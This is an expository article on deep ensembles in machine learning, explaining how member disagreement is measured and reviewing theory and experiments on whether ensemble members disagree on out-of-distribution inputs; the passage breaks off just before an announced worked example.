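# Why ensemble members may agree on out-of-distribution inputs, and what determines an ensemble's diversity

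## What is an ensemble, and how is its disagreement measured?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained for the same task. The user combines their predictions, usually by averaging. Engineers first built ensembles for accuracy, since members make different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them. When members disagree on an input, the training data did not determine the answer, and many engineers now also use disagreement as a sign that the input is unlike the training data.

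A single classifier network is poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs because it spreads its probability over a fixed list of classes, which usually has no class for "none of these". *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, gave its top-ranked digit an average probability of 91 percent on random noise.

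Most of the research concerns deep ensembles, which are groups of neural networks that share one design and are trained separately on the same data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016, usually cited by its 2017 conference version). Competition entrants already averaged networks to improve accuracy, and the new question was whether the average also gives good estimates of uncertainty. Each network is trained to output probabilities, using a loss that is lowest on average when those probabilities match the true ones, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of these outputs. The recommended default is five networks. Every network gets the whole training set, whereas in the older practice of bagging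 each member gets its own random resample. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63 percent of the distinct data points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks perform worse.

An input is in-distribution if it is likely under the distribution of the training inputs, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely under that distribution or outside its support, meaning that the distribution never produces it. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) use this working definition in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, but add that no universal mathematical definition exists and that nobody can prove a detection method sound without one. Benchmark builders avoid this problem by choosing a second dataset and treating it as OOD. For a digit classifier, that might be blurred digits, letters of the alphabet or photographs of shoes,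 which are unfamiliar in different ways.

### Members as samples from a posterior

The usual justification for treating disagreement as informative comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability for each possible model before seeing any data. For a neural network, people usually state the prior over the weights. Each setting of the weights computes a function from inputs to outputs, so a prior over weights implies a prior over functions, which is what matters for predictions. After seeing data, the Bayesian multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability the model gave to the observed labels, then rescales to get the posterior. Models that fit the data badly lose nearly all their probability, and those that fit equally well keep the ratio the prior gave them.

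Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which of the models consistent with the data is right, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes themselves. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) illustrates it with a fair coin, for which the best possible prediction is a 50% chance of heads, however many tosses the model has seen.

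Nobody can compute the posterior over a large network's weights exactly, so in practice people use a few samples from an approximation to it. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that a deep ensemble should count as such a set of samples. Training finds weights that fit the data well, and these weights have high posterior probability. Training from different random starts ends in different loss basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. On this view, the ensemble's members are draws from different peaks of the posterior. Researchers still rely on this interpretation, for instance in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026).

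Treating an ensemble as approximate Bayesian inference is an interpretation, though, not a theorem. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) points out that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior, because its members sit only at the posterior's peaks. Wilson and Izmailov argue, in effect, that the members need not be faithful posterior samples if their averaged prediction is right. In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) make the correspondence exact by letting the data choose the prior. Their prior puts all its probability on the networks that training found. If those networks all fit the data equally well, the data cannot shift probability between them, and the posterior equals the prior. The proof is sound, but it does not settle how much the members should differ, because infinitely many such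 priors do equally well by the paper's criterion and they give no rule for choosing the one with the best uncertainty estimates.

A weaker interpretation avoids the dispute. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treats members as samples from the distribution of networks that a training procedure produces across random seeds. This is true by construction, and the measures of disagreement below require no further assumptions. Under this interpretation, disagreement measures sensitivity to the seed. Whether it also measures epistemic uncertainty depends on how good the Bayesian interpretation is.

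Bayesian reasoning isn't needed to see why disagreement can signal an unfamiliar input. *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, a 2023 Google PAIR explainer co-written by Lakshminarayanan, explains that the loss pushes every member towards the same answers where there are training data. Away from the data there are generally no such constraints, so members settle into different predictions, each of which may be overconfident. An early test by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues was consistent with this. They showed letters to an ensemble trained on digits and found that its members disagreed more on the letters that looked least like digits and agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1.

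According to D'Angelo and Henning, disagreement can signal out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs only if the models in the posterior agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones. Training directly encourages the in-distribution agreement, but it only leaves ensemble members free to disagree on OOD inputs, where they may still agree. Experiments on trained networks have given mixed results on whether they disagree there.

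### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose M members each assign an input a list of K class probabilities. The list from member m is pₘ, and the average of the M lists is p̄.

The crudest measure is pairwise label disagreement, the share of pairs of members whose top classes differ. It is easy to interpret but doesn't account for the probability each member assigns to its top class.

Variance keeps that information. In classification, disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. In regression, where each member predicts a number, it is the variance of those numbers.

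Mutual information is the most common choice for classifiers. It uses entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

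Kirsch explains the mutual information I as the average amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if we learned which member had made the prediction. If all members predict the same thing, learning this changes nothing, and I is zero. The mutual information also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member's prediction and the ensemble's. Because p̄ is the average of the pₘ, its entropy equals −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ ln p̄ₖ, and subtracting the members' average entropy leaves this average divergence, (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ ln(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the sum of these divergences instead of their average, so their figure is M times the mutual information.

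Rearranging the definition gives an identity that much of the later argument turns on:

ensemble uncertainty = disagreement + average single-model uncertainty

When uncertainty is measured by entropy, the disagreement term is mutual information. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) derives the same identity for variance, with U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ² as the measure of uncertainty. Similarly, in regression, if each network outputs a mean and a noise variance, the variance of the combined prediction is the average of the noise variances plus the variance of the means.

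### An example with two members

Take two classes, A and B, and two members. The table gives each measure for five pairs of predictions.

| Members' probabilities of A | Average | Entropy of the average (nats) | Average member entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Variance | Top classes differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 | yes |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | tie |
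| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | yes |
| 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.795 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.08 | no |

Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, and so do two predictions of 0.5. The averaged prediction is therefore maximally uncertain in both cases. Mutual information distinguishes them, since it is 0.37 nats for the first pair and zero for the second. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that mutual information is zero whenever the predictions are identical, however uncertain they are. The last two rows show why label disagreement can mislead. It treats the trivial difference between 0.51 and 0.49 as a complete split and misses the much larger difference between 0.99 and 0.6.

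The identity also limits disagreement. Entropy cannot exceed ln K, so mutual information cannot exceed ln K minus the members' average entropy. If two-class members have an average entropy of 0.6 nats, their mutual information can be at most about 0.09 nats. Xia and Bouganis (2022) note in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that high mutual information requires members to contradict each other confidently. If every member spreads its probability widely on an unfamiliar input, ensemble entropy will be high but disagreement will be low.

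*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias might spread belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1, and the mutual information between the bias and the next toss is then about 0.19 nats. Someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, gets the maximum of 0.69 nats, despite knowing far more about the coin. This may not matter much for an alarm, since it is supposed to detect conflict, but it means that a low reading is weak evidence of knowledge.

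An ensemble's members can also agree and still be wrong. If the true class is B and both members give A a probability of 0.9, the ensemble is confidently wrong, but every measure of disagreement is zero. Disagreement can be related to error through the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Abe and colleagues show that the members' average Brier score exceeds the ensemble's by exactly the variance. With predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, one member scores 0.02 and the other 1.62, whichever class is true. Their average is 0.82, the ensemble scores 0.50, and the difference of 0.32 is the variance in the table. Since the ensemble's score cannot be negative, the members' average error is at least as large as the variance. It can be much larger, as it is when both members are confident in the same wrong class.

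### Scoring a detector

To detect OOD inputs, an engineer picks a threshold and flags every input on which the members' disagreement exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more OOD inputs but also flags more familiar ones. Papers summarise this trade-off with two numbers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. A detector that guesses at random gets 50 percent, and a perfect one gets 100 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that either class can count as positive, provided that one reverses the sign of the scores when swapping the classes.

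FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of the positives, and lower is better. Its value depends on which class is treated as positive, and papers differ on this. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95 percent of in-distribution inputs. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95 percent of OOD inputs.

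These conventions can give very different values of FPR@95. Suppose 90 percent of familiar inputs have a disagreement of 1, the other 10 percent have a disagreement of 3, and every OOD input has a disagreement of 2. AUROC is 90 percent under either convention. With OOD as the positive class, a threshold just below 2 catches every OOD input and wrongly flags 10 percent of the familiar ones, so FPR@95 is 10 percent. With in-distribution as the positive class, accepting 95 percent of familiar inputs requires accepting some with a disagreement of 3. That threshold also accepts every OOD input, so FPR@95 is 100 percent. FPR@95 figures from different papers therefore can't be safely compared without checking which convention each paper uses.

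Both scores measure only how well a detector separates two collections of inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when OOD inputs count as positive, the ideal detector ranks inputs by their probability under the OOD distribution divided by their probability under the training distribution, a ratio that does not depend on labels. For an exact Bayesian model, by contrast, mutual information is the expected regret under log loss, where regret is how much worse the model's prediction is than the best possible one. Paplhám and colleagues took photographs that had each been labelled by about fifty people and treated the spread of those labels as the truth. They then ranked fourteen uncertainty methods, including deep ensembles, by how well they identified regret and by how well they detected OOD inputs. The two rankings were almost unrelated,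 with a correlation of 0.18 for OOD images similar to the training set and 0.04 for dissimilar ones. On a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. A method's AUROC on OOD inputs therefore does not reliably show whether it identifies the inputs where the model's predictions could be improved.

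## Why does fitting the same data not make members disagree elsewhere?

The training loss does not constrain predictions away from the data, so the learning procedure determines them there. This procedure includes the architecture, the distribution of the starting weights, the optimiser and any penalty on large weights. The members of a deep ensemble share all of these, and their different random draws may or may not change the prediction at a given unfamiliar input.

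Fitting the same data therefore leaves members free to disagree elsewhere but doesn't make them do so. To conclude that they will disagree, we must also assume that the training procedure produces solutions that differ wherever the data allow. Some procedures do this and some don't, and nobody designed ordinary training to do it.

### Two hypotheses

Ensemble members that fit the same data can agree everywhere else, even when Bayesian inference is exact. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) gives a small example, which D'Angelo and Henning used again in their longer paper. The model class contains just two functions, g and h, whose outputs differ at every input. The data come from g, and all the training inputs lie in a bounded region. Once there are enough data to rule out h, every member drawn from the posterior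 is g, so the members agree completely both inside and outside the region.

For example, suppose labels are 0 or 1, g gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 at every input, and h gives it 0.1. Starting from even odds, each observed 1 multiplies the odds in favour of g by nine, and each observed 0 divides them by nine. Nine 1s and one 0 therefore give odds of 9⁸, or about 43 million to one, in favour of g. Even if those ten inputs are very close together, observing their labels removes the disagreement at any distance from them.

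The inference is exact and the model class contains the truth, so poor approximation does not explain this agreement. The members' predictions may even be correct, if g still holds outside the region, but a detector that relies on disagreement will miss every OOD input.

A neural network can approximate almost any function, including a third one, h′, that equals g inside the region and differs from it outside. No data from the region can separate g from h′, so their relative odds stay where the prior put them. If those odds are even, five independently drawn members will all be the same function only about 6 percent of the time. If the prior favours g by 99 to 1, all five will be g about 95 percent of the time, and the ensemble will usually show no disagreement anywhere. A flexible model class ensures that functions like h′ exist, but the members' disagreement depends on how probable those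 functions are. Some priors do spread probability widely over functions that behave differently far from the data, but that is a property of those priors, not of Bayesian inference.

### A linear example

The same thing happens under plain gradient descent, with no Bayesian assumptions. Suppose each member uses the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single input, (1, 0), with target 1. Each member draws both starting weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, then minimises the squared error, (w₁ − 1)².

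The derivative of this loss is 2(w₁ − 1) with respect to w₁ and zero with respect to w₂. Training therefore brings w₁ to 1 in every member and leaves w₂ at its starting value. The table shows three members with arbitrary starting weights.

| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Trained weights | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (1, 2) | Prediction at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −0.6) | (1, −0.6) | 1 | −0.2 | 3 |
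| (−0.3, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) | 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 2.0 | 3 |

At (1, 2) a trained member predicts 1 + 2w₂, so the standard deviation across members is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. At (3, 0) every member predicts 3, so the standard deviation is zero, even though both points are at distance 2 from the only training input. Every member extrapolates in a straight line to (3, 0) because all members are linear, but the single observation is no evidence that the true function does the same.

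Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes the remaining disagreement. It adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, where λ is a small positive number. The gradient for w₂ is now 2λw₂, so training shrinks w₂ towards zero from any starting value, while w₁ settles at 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.01, every member ends up predicting 0.99 at (1, 2) and 2.97 at (3, 0), so the spread is zero at both. In practice the spread may not vanish entirely, because a member that stops training early keeps some of its initial w₂. The data still provide no information about w₂, but the penalty leads every member to the same function among those that nearly fit.

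The argument extends to any linear model f(x) = w · x trained by gradient descent on squared error. The gradient of (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)² is 2(w · xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, a multiple of the training input xᵢ, so training can only change w by adding weighted sums of training inputs. Split a new input x into x∥, the part that some weighted sum of the training inputs can reproduce, and x⊥, the part orthogonal to all of them. After training without weight decay,

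f(x) = w\* · x∥ + w₀ · x⊥

where w₀ is the member's starting weights and w\* is the fitted solution. The first term is the same for every member. The second has a standard deviation of σ‖x⊥‖, where σ is the standard deviation of each starting weight. For the input (1, 2), x⊥ is (0, 2), and the formula gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 again.

Distance from the data does not appear in this formula. The members agree perfectly at (1000, 0), far from the training input, but have a spread of 0.05 at (1, 0.1), which is almost a copy of it. With a second training input at (0, 1), no input would have an orthogonal part, so the members would agree across the whole plane. Similarly, linear models trained on images of digits would disagree only about images that no weighted sum of the training images can reproduce, such as one with a bright spot in a corner that is black in every training image.

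Neural networks are not linear in their inputs, but a typical network is linear in the features its last layer receives. If those features stayed fixed, the formula would apply with features in place of inputs. Training changes the features too, so this simple algebra isn't enough to determine which functions networks converge on.

### Simplicity bias

Experiments suggest that networks share a tendency to learn a simple function when a more complex one would fit the data equally well, even without a strong penalty on the weights. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

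Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure simplicity bias. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using only that feature. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because a single threshold separates the two classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four pieces. In one dataset, one of the 50 input coordinates was linear, the rest were 5-slab, and any single coordinate was enough to predict the label perfectly.

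To find out which coordinates a trained network relied on, Shah and colleagues scrambled some of them, replacing their values in each test input with those from another, randomly chosen input. This breaks the link between those coordinates and the label. They scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The score fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the linear coordinate but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all 49 others, which also barely changed the networks' raw outputs. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The same networks could learn the slabs, reaching 100 percent accuracy on them when Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate. They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. When a dataset has one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and d − 2 coordinates of noise, gradient descent makes the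 weights on the linear coordinate roughly √d times as large as those on the slab.

Shah and colleagues' image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten digit on a small colour photograph. One class has a zero above a car, and the other has a one above a truck. Four standard image networks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were scrambled, and 1.00 when the photographs were scrambled. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

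No training image shows a zero above a truck, and the two halves of such an image point to different classes. The training data don't determine which half matters, so the members of an ensemble that represented this uncertainty would disagree. Members with the bias that Shah and colleagues measured would all classify the image by its digit, about as confidently as they classify a familiar image.

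Shah and colleagues also tested ensembles, but measured accuracy rather than OOD detection. They used small training sets so that individual networks would make mistakes. When every coordinate was a 5-slab, and so equally simple, separately trained networks came to rely on different coordinates. Each had a test accuracy of about 75 percent, and ensembles of five and ten improved on that by about 15 and 20 percent. When one coordinate was linear but noisy and the rest were clean 7-slabs, every network relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified the same inputs, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75 percent. In these experiments, the random start determined which of several equally simple features a network used, but it did not lead any network to rely on a complex feature instead of a simple one.

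*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) tried many more random starts, training 32 networks that differed only in their seeds. The training images were collages of four blocks, each of which predicted the label. On test collages where only the digit block was informative, the best network reached 99.7 percent accuracy. When only one of the other three blocks was informative, the best network scored between 50.0 and 51.2 percent, about chance. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the MNIST-CIFAR experiment with a four-layer network. Swapping the digits between classes produced nearly 100 percent error, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. Using Muon, a newer optimiser, did not change this reliance on the digits. The network began to use the photographs only after Yunis repeatedly retrained it while blocking the weight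 directions that earlier rounds had relied on most.

### How general is the bias?

Perfect correlation between the simple feature and the label is an extreme case. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) varied the correlation on MNIST-CIFAR and two similar datasets. At 100 percent, the networks followed the digit alone and got 0 percent right on the worst-classified combination of top and bottom halves. At 99 and 95 percent, where some training images had mismatched halves, the networks learned the complex feature well. Even at 100 percent, a simple classifier fitted to the network's last-layer features could recover the complex feature on the two easier datasets, though not reliably on MNIST-CIFAR. So a network whose output ignores the complex feature may still represent it internally. But an ensemble's diversity depends on its members' outputs,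 and members with rich internal features still agree if their last layers all discard the same ones.

The choice of optimiser also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Shah and colleagues found the same extreme bias with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found Adam more resistant to the bias. They proved that, on data from three Gaussian clusters, gradient descent gives a two-layer network a straight decision boundary that uses one coordinate, while a simplified Adam gives a bent boundary that uses both. On MNIST-CIFAR with a 95 percent correlation, accuracy on the worst combination was 0.8 percent with SGD and 14 percent with Adam. The SGD figure is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper's good results at 95 percent,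 and differences in training set-up presumably explain the gap.

Other papers question whether simplicity is the right description.

- *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) found that relative difficulty matters. A network kept more than 98 percent accuracy from the intended feature when the competing feature was harder to learn, and fell to nearly 50 percent when it was easier.
- *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that networks used a simple feature only for the subgroups of examples that had carried it in training, more like a decision tree with several levels than a single rule.
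- *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) argues that a feature's direction in input space can determine whether a network is able to learn it at all.

These papers disagree about which functions training prefers, but how much an ensemble's members disagree depends on whether they share a preference. The dissenting papers give little reason to think they don't, since members that all train with Adam share Adam's bias, and members with one architecture share its geometric limits. Some theory also supports convergence. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that when a two-layer network starts from small weights, its features soon gather along a handful of directions, which are the same however wide the network is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe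 learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a model and its data. In this account, a network learns a complex feature only when there are enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the longer description of the model. If that is right, members trained on the same data should tend to switch from simple to complex features together.

Most of this evidence comes from datasets that researchers built to have one very easy feature. In ordinary data, several features may be about equally simple, as they were in the 5-slab experiment, and different seeds can then produce members that disagree.

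### Why a guarantee needs a definition of OOD

A guarantee that ensemble members disagree on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs would have to state that their disagreement exceeds a given threshold on every such input. This requires an agreed definition of OOD, which the field lacks. D'Angelo and Henning explain why the obvious definitions have problems.

Defining OOD inputs as everything outside the support of the training distribution may be too broad, because photographs probably occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel arrays. A little camera noise is enough to move an image off that surface, so the definition would make a slightly grainy photograph OOD, although a useful classifier should accept it.

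Another option is to call an input OOD when its probability density is below some threshold. In high dimensions, this can treat inputs that practically never occur as in-distribution. For example, a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, has its highest density at the centre, e³⁹² times the density at a typical sample. Any threshold that accepts typical samples must therefore also accept the centre, even though samples lie about 28 units away and essentially never come near it.

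The typical set in information theory, the region that contains nearly all samples, does exclude the centre. However, D'Angelo and Henning point out that a criterion based on it would have to look at sets of inputs, whereas a detector has to judge inputs one at a time.

Whether a method works can depend on how OOD is defined. In the linear example without weight decay, both (1, 2) and (3, 0) are outside the support of the training data, but disagreement detects only the first. If an input instead counts as OOD exactly when it has a part orthogonal to the training inputs, disagreement is a perfect detector with enough members, because it is zero on every other input. But this definition only describes what the method detects. D'Angelo and Henning note that outlier detection methods often implicitly introduce their own definition in this way.

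Testing an ensemble on chosen out-of-distribution datasets cannot show that its members will disagree on all other out-of-distribution inputs. Test sets work well for measuring in-distribution accuracy because the test inputs and future inputs come from the same distribution. A random sample of 10,000 held-out inputs is enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy to within about one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. Out-of-distribution inputs are defined only as everything else, which gives no distribution to sample from, so good results on letters and shoes don't establish how the ensemble will behave on other inputs. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of MNIST's size, and D'Angelo and Henning observe that no list of chosen datasets can cover a space like that. In the linear example, a large ensemble would score perfectly on a benchmark of (1, 2), (1, −3) and (0,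 5) but still fail to detect that (3, 0) is out-of-distribution.

D'Angelo and Henning suggest searching for inputs where disagreement is low and checking that they resemble the training data, rather than choosing unfamiliar inputs and checking that disagreement is high. This directs the search to where failures would occur, though it still relies on a finite sample and some standard of resemblance. They examined the idea on pairs of MNIST digits, using exact Bayesian inference for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In the two-dimensional slices of image space they plotted, the points of lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

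## Do trained ensembles disagree more on unfamiliar inputs?

Ensemble members tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, but in most direct tests their disagreement has been a weaker sign of unfamiliarity than their individual uncertainty. Only experiments could establish this, because calculating disagreement doesn't explicitly compare the new input with the training inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes this point about networks that stand in for engineering simulations.

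In an encouraging early result, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' digit ensembles disagreed more on letters that looked less like digits. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on shifted data. According to *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026), every method did poorly, but an ensemble of five networks did best. An ensemble's uncertainty is the sum of its members' disagreement and their average individual uncertainty. Many researchers attributed the ensembles' advantage to disagreement, but it could have come from either term.

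### Comparing inputs on which single models are equally unsure

Abe and colleagues separated the two terms in 2022. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They then compared the familiar test images with three kinds of shifted image:

- new photographs that other researchers had collected by the original procedure (CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2);
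- ImageNet pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (CINIC-10);
- familiar test images with added blur, fog or noise.

These shifts can hurt accuracy badly. One ensemble classified 93.4 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 67.9 percent of the CINIC-10 images.

Variance across members was higher on the shifted images, as the usual account predicts. Abe and colleagues then checked whether it was still higher among images on which single models were equally unsure. The check has three steps:

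1. For each image, compute the variance of the members' probabilities and the average of the members' own uncertainties.
2. Fit a curve giving the expected variance at each level of average uncertainty, once for the familiar images and once for the shifted ones.
3. Compare the curves. If unfamiliarity makes members disagree beyond making each of them unsure, the curve for shifted images should be the higher one.

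An invented example shows why the check matters. Suppose the members' predictions have a variance of 0.02 on every clear image and 0.10 on every ambiguous one, whether familiar or shifted. If 10 percent of familiar images and 40 percent of shifted images are ambiguous, and the rest are clear, the mean variance is 0.028 on familiar images and 0.052 on shifted ones. The mean is nearly twice as high on shifted images, although a shifted image causes no more disagreement than a familiar image of the same kind.

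Abe and colleagues' ensembles behaved much like this. In their two main examples, the areas under the curves for familiar and shifted images differed by about 1 percent. In most other cases the difference was a few percent or not statistically significant. To test significance, they shuffled the familiar and shifted images together 100 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the original ones. Using mutual information instead of variance led to the same conclusion. The exceptions, such as an ensemble of DenseNet-169 networks on images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, followed no consistent pattern across networks and datasets. Variance was higher on shifted images almost entirely because each network was unsure about more of them.

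An ensemble's variance equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging its members' predictions. Starting from a single ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, Abe and colleagues measured how much each image's Brier score improved with an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, and how much it improved with one wider network about as accurate as the ensemble. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

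Part of that correlation arises because both improvements are measured against the same network's score. Where that network made a bad mistake, almost any better model improves on it a lot. To control for this, Abe and colleagues replaced either the ensemble with a second single network of similar accuracy, or the large network with a second ensemble of similar accuracy. They could not distinguish the resulting patterns of improvement from the original one. So high variance seems to mark inputs that a larger network would handle better, whether or not those inputs are familiar.

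Comparing only inputs with the same average uncertainty can remove part of the effect of interest, because an unfamiliar input may make the members disagree by making each member's prediction less certain.

Abe and colleagues give a partial answer using a Gaussian process, a model in which the unknown function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5 and examined its predictions between −5 and 0. Among inputs with equal noise, the posterior variance was still much higher outside the range of the data, so this kind of comparison can find a gap where one exists. However, the noise in their example follows a fixed formula, sin²(x) + 0.01, that does not depend on where the data lie. Controlling for this noise therefore cannot hide an effect of unfamiliarity in the way that controlling for a network's own uncertainty can. The image experiments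 thus support a narrower claim, that variance adds little information beyond average single-model uncertainty.

### Disagreement as the detector's score

The objection does not apply when a detector uses disagreement itself as its score. Xia and Bouganis tested such a score in 2022 with five ResNet-50s, larger relatives of ResNet-18, trained on 200 of ImageNet's classes. Their OOD images belonged to none of these classes and came from nine datasets, which ranged from ImageNet categories similar to the training classes to colonoscopy video frames and random noise. The table gives averages over the nine datasets, in percent.

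| Score | Networks used | FPR@95 (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | one | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| Mutual information | five | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | five | 58.0 | 88.2 |
| Average of the members' entropies | five | 57.5 | 88.1 |
| Energy | one | 47.7 | 88.6 |
| Average of the members' energies | five | 43.4 | 90.2 |

Mutual information did much better than guessing, so the members tended to disagree more on OOD images. But the disagreement among five networks was a worse detector than the entropy of just one of them. On iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, FPR@95 was 90.1 percent for mutual information, 59.2 percent for one network's entropy and 52.3 percent for the averaged entropy.

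The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy plus the mutual information, so comparing the rows for the two entropies shows what disagreement adds. On average it added almost nothing. It helped on a dataset of textures and made results slightly worse on several others. Xia and Bouganis tested only one ensemble, so the small difference between 57.5 and 58.0 could be due to chance, but the 17-point gap between mutual information and single-network entropy is much less likely to be.

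Xia and Bouganis attribute the gap to the fact that mutual information depends on how confidently members contradict each other. Suppose five members classify an image into one of 200 classes, and each assigns its highest probability to a different class and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The mutual information is 1.57 nats if that highest probability is 0.98, but 0.27 nats if it is 0.2. The second figure is lower, even though the members' top choices still all differ, because most of the probability lies on classes to which all five assign the same probability.

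Ensemble members can be unsure and still disagree strongly. For example, five members could each spread their probability evenly over non-overlapping sets of 40 classes. Each would have an entropy of 3.69 nats, and the mutual information would be 1.61 nats, or ln 5, the highest value that five members can reach. Strong disagreement becomes impossible only when the members' average entropy is close to its maximum. Xia and Bouganis's ensemble members did not divide up the classes this way, and mutual information was low on the OOD images with high average entropy. Disagreement failed as a score partly because single-network uncertainty worked well.

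The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best of the entropy-based scores. This dataset contains OOD images chosen because a trained ResNet had classified them with high confidence, which excludes most images that a single network's uncertainty would catch. Xia and Bouganis suggest that their ensemble members were also individually confident on these images, and so could contradict each other. They mention a similar result in machine translation, where disagreement helps detect when models confidently copy a sentence instead of translating it. If their suggestion is right, disagreement is most useful for catching confident mistakes that the members do not share, though neither kind of score would catch the shared ones.

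### Why ensembles still detect better than their members

An ensemble can be a better detector than its members even if disagreement is a poor signal. In the table, averaging the five members' entropies lowered FPR@95 from 62.1 to 57.5 percent, and averaging their energies lowered it from 47.7 to 43.4 percent, although neither average measures disagreement.

Xia and Bouganis's explanation is that each member is itself a detector and that members make different errors. Averaging their scores cancels some of these errors, just as averaging predictions cancels some classification errors. The following invented example has two familiar images, A and B, and two OOD images, C and D.

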